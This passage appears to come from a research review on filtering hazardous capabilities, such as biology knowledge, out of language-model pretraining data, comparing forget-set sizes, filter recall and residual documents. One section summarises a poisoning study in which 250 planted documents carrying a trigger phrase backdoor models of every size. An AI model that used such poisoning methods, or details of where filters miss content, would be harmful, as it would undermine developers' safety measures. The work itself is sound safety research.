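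But no small set of documents accounts for most of the increase in perplexity. Removing the top 1% produced 22% of the increase seen when the top 25% were removed, and removing the top 10% produced 60%. Perplexity was still rising when a quarter of the corpus had been removed. This resembles the more diffuse of the two worked cases in the second section, though the measure here is different and the total possible increase is unknown.

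Part of the rise comes from shorter training. The researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so a smaller corpus meant fewer training steps, and they had no comparison with random removal. Removing the top blocks and removing the bottom blocks reduce the number of steps equally, so the gap of about 17 points between the two at 25% must come from the choice of blocks. It is less clear how much of the continued rise comes from shorter training, which should matter more as more blocks are removed. The ten passages are also ordinary Wikipedia text, and much of what helps to predict them is general knowledge of English and encyclopaedia style, which is probably spread widely across the corpus.

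To test removal on facts, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million short examples drawn from Wikipedia abstracts, which raised its accuracy on a set of fact questions from 10.7% to 33.7%. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far accuracy fell. They ran the test with both the standard scores and corrected scores that use the negative log-odds, which restores the weight of confidently predicted words. For gradient similarity and EK-FAC, the corrected version below also counts only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each example.

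| Method | Accuracy drop, standard scores | Accuracy drop, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

These figures are for the largest removal tested, and each pair compares removals of the same size. With TRAK, changing the loss made the removal almost five times as effective. If a developer removes the top-ranked documents and the capability survives, that result alone doesn't show whether the influence is diffuse or the ranking missed the right documents.

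### Do the highest-scoring documents contain the capability?

One way to separate these explanations is to start with documents known to matter and see whether they score highly. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four points of English grammar and for facts about the world. For each grammatical point, they removed every sentence they could find that showed it, then trained one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept the test questions that only the full-corpus model got right, where they had good reason to think the removed sentences were responsible. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences showed the same grammatical point.

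One of the four grammatical points concerned words such as "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, filtering reduced accuracy on this point from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell to about chance or below on three of the four points. The exception was sentences beginning with "There are", which the models learned easily and the filter may have partly missed.

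Filtering worked much less well for facts. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The model trained on Wikipedia had known roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The filtered model failed on 261 of these but still answered about 60% correctly, so it must have relied on other text or on plausible guesses.

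The next table shows the best result of any influence method on the questions that filtering affected. To focus on the property itself, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct answer than a wrong one.

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | 86% |
| Words like "anymore", and word order in questions | up to 51% |
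| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

On average the removed sentences scored higher than others, so the scores do reflect the property. For facts, though, most of the top-ranked sentences were not among those removed. In the rankings that K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, produced on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some of the top ten were fragments, such as a place name followed by a date.

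Many of these sentences may have helped indirectly. "The boy hurt his knee" does not contain "himself", but it shows that a boy goes with a masculine pronoun. The researchers found that most of the grammatical sentences without the target property were related to it in some such way. If this indirect support is real, a forget set containing only documents that state the hazardous content would leave some influence behind. If it is partly an error of the scoring method, a forget set of top-ranked documents would needlessly include harmless text. The researchers did not retrain without the indirect sentences, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

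Yu and colleagues used invented facts in their test, so it is clear which documents taught each fact. As an earlier section described, EK-FAC recovered a smaller share of the responsible documents when each fact had 50 of them instead of one. TRAK did worse, falling from about 90% to below 10%. The 50 documents taught the same fact in different wording and with different examples, so grouping near-copies would not have solved the problem.

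The researchers then added one distractor for each real document, written in the same form as the test question but about a different invented function. TRAK now recovered almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC recovered at most 18%. This seems to be mainly because the distractors were only 12 tokens long, roughly a tenth as long as the real documents, so they had little irrelevant text to dilute their average scores. With the corrected scores, EK-FAC recovered at least 98% of the right documents despite the distractors.

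BM25, a keyword-search formula, found between 89% and 100% of the relevant documents with distractors present. It had an advantage because each invented function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents. BM25 might have the same advantage for a hazard that depends on a named pathogen or chemical, but probably not for a general laboratory skill. In a real corpus, short quiz questions about harmless biology could act as distractors and push longer protocols down the ranking.

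### From a share of influence to a loss of capability

Even if every influence score were exact and the effects were additive, removing a given share of the influence need not remove the same share of the capability. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, the relevant documents together raise the log-odds of the right one by 8, and the rest of the corpus favours neither. If the developer removes 80% of that influence, the log-odds fall to 1.6. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 83%, so it still answers correctly if it picks the more likely answer.

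In the second case, the rest of the corpus lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 7, so they are only 1 before any documents are removed. Removing 20% of the influence reduces them to −0.6, and the model gets the question wrong. Removing the same share of influence can therefore be far more than enough to make the model fail one question and far too little for another, and a test with many questions will include both kinds.

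Redundancy usually makes a capability harder to remove than the forget set's share of measured influence suggests. In the example of the 100 copies, the documents that teach the fact have almost no measured influence, so a forget set could hold 99% of the corpus's measured influence and contain none of them. A high share is therefore weak evidence that the capability will be removed. A low share doesn't prove that the capability will survive, because the few documents removed may include an indispensable step.

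The share of measured influence held by the top-ranked documents is more useful for deciding what to test. If a small set holds much of the influence, retraining without it is a sensible first experiment, and comparing the result with removal of an equally large random set shows whether the top-ranked documents matter more to the capability than random ones. If no small set does, the results on arithmetic suggest grouping documents by kind and removing one kind at a time. Either way, the developer should test the retrained model with questions in more than one format.

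## How much of a corpus has been removed to prevent a capability?

Several groups have removed a whole subject from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They chose what to remove by topic, using keyword lists, classifiers or database labels, rather than by scoring documents for influence. When the removal works, it shows that the amount removed was sufficient for that model and those tests. A smaller amount might also have been sufficient, because some of the removed text may have taught the model nothing relevant. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a topic filter can also miss text that improves a model's ability in a subject without being about that subject.

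### Filtering biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-documented experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion, used in the annealing phase, came from about 89 million documents and included more scientific papers and worked instructions.

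Their strong filter uses a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from papers closely related to the hazard. It removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents (about 8.3 million). A weaker filter removed the same documents from pretraining, but in the annealing phase a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged, and the filter removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents (about 4.4 million). The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

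The researchers tested the models on two versions of the WMDP-Bio test. One keeps the multiple-choice format but leaves out questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. The other is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each answer. Random guessing gives 25% on both. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language, including MMLU.

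| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weaker filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

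The strong filter reduced the cloze score to chance. On multiple choice, it removed only about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and the weaker filter removed half. The remaining margin could be knowledge that survived the filtering or skill at ruling out wrong options, which doesn't help on the cloze test. The small differences between filters mean little, since a multiple-choice score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

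Further training also suggests that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not just suppressed. They resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related papers, more than ten times as much training as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. They could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

The removed set was probably larger than it had to be. In the last row of the table, the classifier returned some of the flagged documents to the pretraining data, and the scores stayed about the same. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much smaller set removed, 0.94% of the pretraining documents (3.9 million) and 2.02% of the annealing documents (1.8 million), but they did not test it in their main experiments. Testing it would show whether a pretraining cut one-ninth the size is enough.

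### How classification errors enlarge the set

Two numbers describe how well a filter picks documents. Recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are relevant. The size of the forget set follows from them:

documents removed = relevant documents × recall ÷ precision.

If a filter has a precision of 50%, it removes twice as many documents as the number of relevant ones it catches. O'Brien and colleagues measured a precision of 58% for their blocklist on a test collection of papers and rewritten papers, and 44% after adding web documents. But more than a third of the documents in each collection were relevant. That share is far smaller in a web corpus, so more of what the filter removes there is harmless.

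The paper's own labels allow a rough estimate for the web. A language model judged about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and marked only 11% as relevant. If that sample is representative, about 4 million of the 34.5 million removed pretraining documents were relevant and some 30 million were not. The 4 million would be just under 1% of the corpus, close to the 0.94% that the smallest filter removed. The two figures are not fully independent, though, because that filter's classifier was trained on the same labels.

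The blocklist's measured recall was 98%, but the web documents in the test had all triggered the blocklist already, so it could not miss any of them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the blocklist catches pages that explain the subject without scientific terms.

A developer who worries more about missing harmful documents than about losing harmless ones will choose a low threshold, which enlarges the set further. In the weaker filter, the classifier rejected any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced the share of annealing documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%.

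Higher accuracy on a test collection doesn't guarantee a better forget set either. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best one had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 on test documents that a language model had written. When they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's score on hazardous questions but raised it slightly. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. It is also possible that the second step put back some harmless-looking documents that were teaching the capability.

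### Removing passages instead of documents

A relevant passage may take up only a small part of an otherwise harmless document. Suppose a million news articles of 1,200 tokens each contain one 60-token passage about a hazardous technique. Removing the articles would delete 1.2 billion tokens, while removing only the passages would delete 60 million. If a developer keeps the articles because they are mostly harmless, the model can still learn from all the passages.

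Models can learn from short fragments within documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French even though its training documents were in English, apparently from short French quotations in them. Influence may therefore look diffuse across documents even when a small share of the tokens accounts for most of it.

Rathi and Radford tested removing individual tokens, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and used a classifier to mark the medical tokens. One version of the method kept the marked tokens in the input but didn't train the model to predict them. The other replaced each marked token with a placeholder.

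To compare token filtering with removing whole documents, the researchers varied the classifier's threshold to filter between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the results. For the same loss of skill in predicting medical text, token filtering reduced skill in predicting biology text by less. This is probably because removing a document also removes harmless text around the relevant passage. Classifier quality does not explain the difference, since the document classifier had the higher F1 score on its own task (0.94, against 0.89 for the token classifier).

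The difference became very large in the 1.8-billion-parameter models. With placeholders, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. These results use the classifier threshold with the best F1 score rather than removing a fixed share of the corpus.

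Token filtering and document filtering both brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. On open-ended medical questions, token filtering made the answers roughly ten times less correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. A developer who looked only at the exam scores might conclude that the two forget sets were equally good.

Filtering individual tokens requires accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels, and when the researchers flipped more labels at random, even small increases in error made filtering much less effective. They found that lowering the threshold can make up for a weak classifier if the model is large enough. A lower threshold catches more medical tokens but also more harmless ones, so the forget set again grows, this time measured in tokens.

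### Nested sets of protein sequences

None of the text experiments clearly shows how the effect changes with the size of the removed set. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though it studies proteins rather than text. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a sequence. The researchers removed nested sets of virus-related entries from a training corpus of about 49.5 million database entries and trained new models on what was left.

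The next table shows how much worse the filtered models became at predicting viral proteins they had not seen. The loss is in nats (natural-log units), and an increase of 0.1 nats lowers the typical probability of the right amino acid by about 10%. The last column divides the additional loss by the number of additional entries.

| Entries removed | Number | Share of corpus | Added loss, 650M model | Added loss, 3B model | Added loss per 100,000 further entries, 650M |
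|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 | not trained | 0.18 |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.006 |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.8% | 0.161 | 0.259 | 0.002 |

Another set covers virus families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus. It contains 130,503 entries (0.26%) and lies between the first two rows.

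At 650 million parameters, the smallest set contains 2.4% of the entries in the largest one and produces 63% of its effect. The additional entries in larger sets each add much less to the effect, as on a steep share curve.

Some of that steepness comes from the test, which has similar numbers of sequences from several groups of viruses, regardless of how common each group was in training. Human-infecting families therefore make up 43% of the test sequences but only 13% of the removed viral entries. Since removing a group mainly hurts predictions for that group, this makes removing the smallest set look more effective than it would on a representative sample.

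The curve also changes with model size. Removing similar non-viral proteins as well as viral ones made no measurable difference at 8 million parameters, but it added 29% to the effect at 650 million and 49% at 3 billion. Larger models seem to learn more from indirectly related entries. If the same is true of text, a developer who finds an adequate forget set with a small model may need a broader set for a large model. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the trend could be partly due to chance.

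The effect of removing a fixed set also grows with model size. Removing all viral entries raised the loss by 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters and 0.173 nats at 3 billion, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster as they grew. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein, and found significant damage only at 650 million parameters and above. A forget set can therefore look useless when tested on a small model that had little skill to lose.

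Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. Even at 3 billion parameters, the computation would cost less than 80 dollars.

### Does one viral family carry most of the influence?

In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral entries, retroviruses account for about 77.5% of the added loss, counting only viral families with at least 20 test sequences. Judging from the sizes of the researchers' datasets, this family supplied 12,703 of the 434,907 removed entries, or 2.9%. This does not necessarily mean that those entries held more than three-quarters of the forget set's influence.

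But the 77.5% only describes which test sequences the model got worse at, so it doesn't show which removed entries caused the damage. It also depends on the test's mix of families. This family supplies 926 of the 5,161 test sequences, or 18%. On average, the model's performance fell about 16 times as much on these as on sequences from other families. If the test had the same mix as the removed entries, and the average drop per sequence stayed the same for this family and for the others, this family's share of the damage would be about a third, which is still eleven times its share of the removed entries.

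Uneven baseline skill explains at least part of the difference. The unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 nats on this family and 1.64 on the next best. Random guessing among 20 amino acids would give 3.0, so the model had more skill to lose on this family than on any other. Across 30 groups, mostly families, the widest filter tended to do more damage to those that the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model predicted better, with a rank correlation of about 0.52. Maiwald and colleagues measured the baseline on half of each family's test sequences and the damage on the other half, so chance variation in the same sequences can't have produced this correlation.

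High baseline skill doesn't rule out concentrated influence, because the model must have learned the skill from something in the corpus. But the evidence suggests that the retrovirus entries weren't a main source of viral skill in general. If they were, performance on other families should depend on them too. At 650 million parameters, filters that removed only some viral families mainly reduced performance on those families. And when the researchers fine-tuned filtered models on the removed data without retroviruses, performance on the other families took about as much training to recover as before.

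The viral capability therefore looks more like a collection of separate skills, each with its own training data, than a single skill that depends on a few entries. It resembles the factual questions in the Cohere study, which shared few influential documents. The 77.5% mostly reflects an uneven baseline and an uneven test, so it doesn't show that removing one family would eliminate most of the capability. Influence within that family may still be concentrated, but nobody has tested this by removing only some of its 12,703 entries.

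An average can also hide groups that filtering barely affects. Removing all viral entries raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.361 nats on one of the five test groups and by only 0.008 on another. A developer worried about a particular hazard would have to measure filtering's effect on it separately.

### What large forget sets cost the rest of the model

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the trade-off by scoring every document for harmfulness and varying the threshold for removal. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, but they describe it as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, mathematics, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology.

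When they filtered too aggressively, they did the most damage in harmless chemistry and biology. They give thresholds but not the share of the corpus removed, so their results don't show how large a forget set can become before this damage starts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weaker one lowered it by 0.1, which fits the idea that the classifier returned useful science to the annealing data. Small differences need caution, though, because the weaker filter raised the score on one reading comprehension test from 47% to 54%. Removing biology probably did not cause that gain, so the choice of replacement text or chance variation between training runs may shift some scores by several points.

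Removing all viral entries barely changed the protein models' loss on non-viral proteins, by at most 0.008 nats at any model size. The harm to other skills was clearer in the medical experiments, where token filtering slightly reduced scores on biology questions and filtering more tokens made the models worse in every area. Larger models partly made up for this because they could learn the wanted skills from less text.

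Most of these comparisons measure the effect of narrowing a corpus while keeping the amount of training the same, so they leave out the loss of training text that comes with a large forget set. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents, Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool, and Maiwald and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. A developer who already uses all the good text available would have to repeat documents or train for less time.

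Some methods avoid deleting the text. Anthropic has tested one of these, GRAM, which keeps dual-use knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can switch off. GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The strong biology filter reduced the cloze score to chance by removing less than 10% of the documents, whereas an 80% cumulative-mass cutoff selected 21% to 62% in the earlier worked cases. Either much of the influence measured outside a set like this is noise, or the remaining documents helped, but not enough for the model to answer without the specialised text. Scoring both the removed and remaining documents for influence would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody appears to have done this for a filtered corpus.

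## How much can the documents left behind still teach?

The strong biology filter left more than nine-tenths of the original corpus in the residual set. Two kinds of document in a residual set can still teach the capability. Missed documents contain the hazardous content, but slipped past the developer's filter or cutoff. Supporting documents help a model learn or infer that content without stating it. A more accurate filter leaves fewer missed documents, but a developer can remove supporting documents only by deleting text that looks harmless.

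Even a good filter can miss many relevant documents. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 4 million of the documents the strong filter removed were relevant. If it caught 98% of all relevant documents, as its measured recall suggests, about 80,000 remained, or 0.02% of the corpus.

### A filter that misses 1%

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how much the documents missed by a filter matter, using Spanish as a harmless stand-in for a hazard. They translated TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, from English into Spanish, producing a dataset with 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. They trained 64-million-parameter models on all the English plus the Spanish that a simulated filter missed. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set the missed share exactly.

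The loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories stayed in the training data. Before measuring the loss, the researchers adjusted for each model's general preference for individual tokens, so that giving all Spanish words a tiny probability would not by itself make a model's loss look worse. The drop therefore reflects more than a general increase in the probability of Spanish words.

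A model can learn so much from the few documents left because the first examples of a language are the most useful. Common words and basic grammar appear in almost every story, so later stories mostly repeat them. Shilov and colleagues note that reducing a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than reducing it from 3 to 2.

To illustrate the effect on a filter, suppose the model gains nothing from the first 7,180 tokens of Spanish, and each tenfold increase after that improves its loss by the same amount. The full 718 million tokens would then improve the loss by five of these equal steps.

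| Share of Spanish missed | Tokens left | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 718 million | 100% |
| 10% | 72 million | 80% |
| 1% | 7.2 million | 60% |
| 0.1% | 718,000 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 72,000 | 20% |

Under this rule, a filter that catches 99% of the Spanish takes away only 40% of what the model would have learned from it.

The same arithmetic explains why a small share of influence mass can be misleading. In the full corpus, a random 1% of the Spanish stories would hold about 1% of the influence mass on Spanish. Once the filter has removed the rest, those stories are the model's only source of Spanish, and in the table they preserve 60% of the improvement. A developer who assumes that a residual set with 1% of the mass will preserve only 1% of the capability could be wrong by a very large factor.

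Spanish is a hard test in some respects. It made up 61% of the original corpus, so a filter that missed 1% of it left a corpus that was about 1.5% Spanish, roughly 75 times the share estimated above for hazardous biology. The Spanish stories were also translations of stories the models were trained on in English, so the models had only the language to learn.

Shilov and colleagues also tried keeping the labelled Spanish in the training data. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, lets labelled text update only a small dedicated set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish then mostly updates the same parameters, because they already handle Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled (144 million tokens), the model knew about as much Spanish after those parameters were zeroed as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A filtered model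 would have learned from all 144 million. This method may therefore work with a forget set that is too incomplete for filtering. In a later experiment, it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

### A fixed number of documents

The residual in the Spanish experiment was measured as a share of a large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether the share matters at all. They studied poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model an unwanted behaviour. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

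Researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The effect of the 250 documents was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's.

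If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, a percentage would be the wrong target for a filter. A filter with a fixed recall misses more documents as the corpus grows, but the number needed to teach the behaviour would stay the same. Shilov and colleagues draw this conclusion from the result and argue that larger models will need more accurate classifiers.

But the gibberish attack is unusually easy to learn. All 250 documents teach one rule, and since the trigger appears nowhere else, no other text contradicts it. A laboratory procedure involves many facts, and a missed document may mention only one of them. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a related attack, in which the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number 250 is therefore evidence that a very small fraction of documents left behind can matter, but it is not an estimate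 of how many missed documents would teach a hazardous skill.

### A minimum share of the training text

Other experiments found that a model can be trained on a fact thousands of times without learning it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them with web text in different proportions. They trained models on the mixtures and tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person.

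A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given 1.28 million biographies, learned almost nothing at 30% but got 80% of the facts right at 40%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and its accuracy was still near zero.

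Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model lowers its average loss most by storing whatever reduces it most per unit of capacity. Storing a rare fact reduces the average loss very little, so the model does better to use the capacity for general patterns in web text. The benefit of learning more such patterns shrinks as capacity grows, and at some point the fact becomes worth storing. Larger models reach that point when the facts make up a smaller share of the training data. The jump was sharp because every biography was equally common. In a real corpus, some facts are far more common than others, so each fact would presumably have its own threshold and the overall change would be more gradual.

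Thresholds of 30% or 40% may be relevant even to a residual of 0.02%, because the explanation for them depends on how often each fact appears. At 30%, the biographies' share was divided among 320,000 people, so each biography accounted for slightly less than one token in a million. The next table puts both sets of experiments in these units. The shares, and the 100 appearances in its third row, are calculated from the published settings.

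| Content | Model size | Times the model saw each item | Share per item, in tokens per million | Did the model learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 70 million | about 3,000 | 0.6 | Almost none |
| Biographies | 410 million | about 200 | 0.16 | Almost none |
| Biographies | 410 million | about 100 | 0.31 | 80% of facts |
| Gibberish trigger | 600 million | 100 | 14 | No |
| Gibberish trigger | 600 million | 250 | 35 | Yes |
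| Gibberish trigger | 13 billion | 250 | 1.6 | Yes |

The 410-million-parameter model learned far more from 100 appearances at the higher share than from 200 at half that share, so repetition alone is not enough. A high share is not enough either, since the 100 poisoned documents failed in the 600-million-parameter model although their share was about 45 times that of the biographies the 410-million-parameter model learned. The tasks differ too much to compare the thresholds exactly, but together the results suggest that a model learns something only if it appears often enough in training, both in absolute terms and relative to everything else.

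The two findings also conflict less on scale than they first appear to. The 410-million-parameter model is about six times as large as the 70-million-parameter one, and its threshold per biography, as a share of the training text, was about a third as high. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the larger model would need about twice as many appearances of each biography. That is much closer to a constant number than to a constant share.

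### Which facts did the filter miss?

The poisoning result is a reason to worry about a thin residual if the missed documents concentrate on a few topics, and the threshold result is a reason for some comfort if they are spread over many. If the 80,000 missed documents estimated above (200 per million) all describe the same ten procedures, each procedure has 8,000 documents, or 20 per million, which is more than ten times the trigger's share in the 13-billion-parameter model. If they instead cover 40,000 separate facts, each fact has two documents, or 0.005 per million, and the model will probably learn few of the facts.

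A keyword filter consistently misses certain kinds of page, such as those written in everyday words or in another language. If a topic is mostly discussed in such pages, the filter may miss nearly all the documents on that topic while catching nearly everything on others, whereas random errors would be spread thinly across topics. A filter could therefore have 98% recall for the whole hazard but zero recall for one dangerous step. Measuring recall separately for each part of the hazard would be more informative.

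Repeating the remaining documents to replace filtered ones can make a model learn more from hazardous documents that the filter missed. Gu and colleagues found that a model learned many more biographies when they used fewer biographies but kept the share of biographical text fixed, since each one then appeared more often. Similarly, if a developer removes half of a collection of scientific papers and repeats the other half to keep the same mixture, any remaining hazardous paper will appear twice as often as before.

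Larger models have lower thresholds, so a small model may learn nothing from a residual that a larger one learns from easily. This also limits what a developer can infer from small models. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may be almost no guide to a larger model's.

Medical filtering seems to show the opposite trend. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective as models grew, even though their classifier made mistakes. However, they measured effectiveness against an unfiltered model of the same size, which also improves with scale. For hazardous capabilities, the filtered model's absolute ability matters more than its gap from the unfiltered model, and that ability can rise with scale even as the gap widens.

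### Grammar without direct examples

Supporting documents would be a problem even for a filter with perfect recall. Grammar is convenient for studying them because researchers can remove every sentence that contains a certain construction and check whether the model learns it anyway.

Sindlinger and colleagues review three earlier studies that reached different conclusions. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun, from the training text. Their models still generalised to the construction, which they attributed to related constructions in the remaining text. A phrase such as "a few days" could supply part of the pattern. Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus for a range of grammatical points and also concluded that models generalise from indirect evidence.

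Oba and colleagues (2024) added sentences containing invented words to the training text, rather than removing sentences. Some were direct evidence for the test, with the invented word as the subject of "loves herself". Others were indirect, with a phrase such as "helping the child" between the invented word and the verb. Models learned from the direct sentences but failed to generalise from the indirect ones.

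These results may be compatible because an ordinary construction resembles many others in the corpus, whereas an invented word occurs only where the researchers put it. If so, supporting documents would be more of a problem for a general laboratory technique, which resembles many harmless ones, than for the properties of a particular agent. The models in the filtering studies may also not have really generalised. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether leftover word combinations kept accuracy modestly above chance.

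The three earlier studies used about 100 million tokens or fewer. Sindlinger and colleagues ran much larger retraining experiments, in which supporting sentences seemed unable to replace direct ones on three of the four grammatical points. But the researchers had deliberately picked points that seemed to depend on specific examples, such as points tied to a small set of words, so their experiments were less likely to find indirect learning.

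The fourth point, sentences beginning with "There are", shows how the documents left after filtering can make up for those removed as the training set grows. Filtering lowered accuracy by 23.2 percentage points with 68 million tokens of training text, but by only 9.6 with 130 million tokens, when the filtered model still got 87.5% right. The larger training set may have contained more direct examples that the filter missed, or the model may have learned the point from related sentences. A developer who saw a capability return with longer training would face the same uncertainty about the cause.

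A score can also rise without showing that the model has learned to prefer the correct sentence. For words such as "anymore", the filtered models scored 18% at the smallest training size and about chance at the largest, so they had mainly lost an early preference for the wrong sentence.

### Facts that survive the removal of their documents

Removing the obvious sources did much less damage for facts. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points (from 20.5% to 17.3%) on facts that the Wikipedia corpus supported, and by 3.7 points (from 18.8% to 15.1%) on the general corpus.

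These small net changes combine larger gains and losses. A fall of 3.2 points is a net loss of only about 103 facts, so the filtered Wikipedia model must have gained roughly 158 facts that the full model got wrong, as well as losing the 261 mentioned earlier. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues of how such gains can happen, removing the sentences about Warsaw makes it a weaker candidate in questions about other capitals, so the model can correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge could mislead in the same way if a filtered model picks the right answer because it no longer recognises the wrong ones.

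Even so, most of the facts the full model could recall survived. Christoph and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, also found that models could recall facts whose two names never appeared together in the matched text. They attributed this to general expectations about likely answers and to transfer from related facts. For example, a model might predict that someone with a Polish name was born in Poland.

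Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested the link between documents and knowledge by changing part of a model's training. They took questions that the model answered correctly at a saved checkpoint and looked for related documents in the text it had trained on since the previous checkpoint. They then edited or replaced those documents and repeated that stretch of training. For simple facts, they looked for documents that mention both names in the fact, such as France and Paris. Two names are not enough to identify a relevant document for multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two science tests, so they used search methods for those.

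Removing the related documents made the model learn fewer facts, so they do contribute. But the documents found by either method didn't fully account for what the model knew. Some of the gap may exist because the model had already trained on other text before the altered stretch began, and may have learned part of the answer there. That can't explain all of it, because Sindlinger and colleagues filtered the entire corpus and trained from scratch, and most of the known facts still remained.

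A cutoff that includes every document stating a fact may therefore fail to remove the fact, at least when a model can guess it from general knowledge. Birthplaces and capitals are fairly easy to guess, especially when the test supplies a list of candidates. The exact temperature or concentration in a laboratory protocol is much harder to guess, so removing the documents that state it should work better, though none of these experiments tested that kind of detail.

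### Putting scattered hints together

A model might also work out a missing fact from documents that each contain only a hint. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, without working through the distances step by step. No fine-tuning example named the city, so a search for examples that did would have found nothing to remove.

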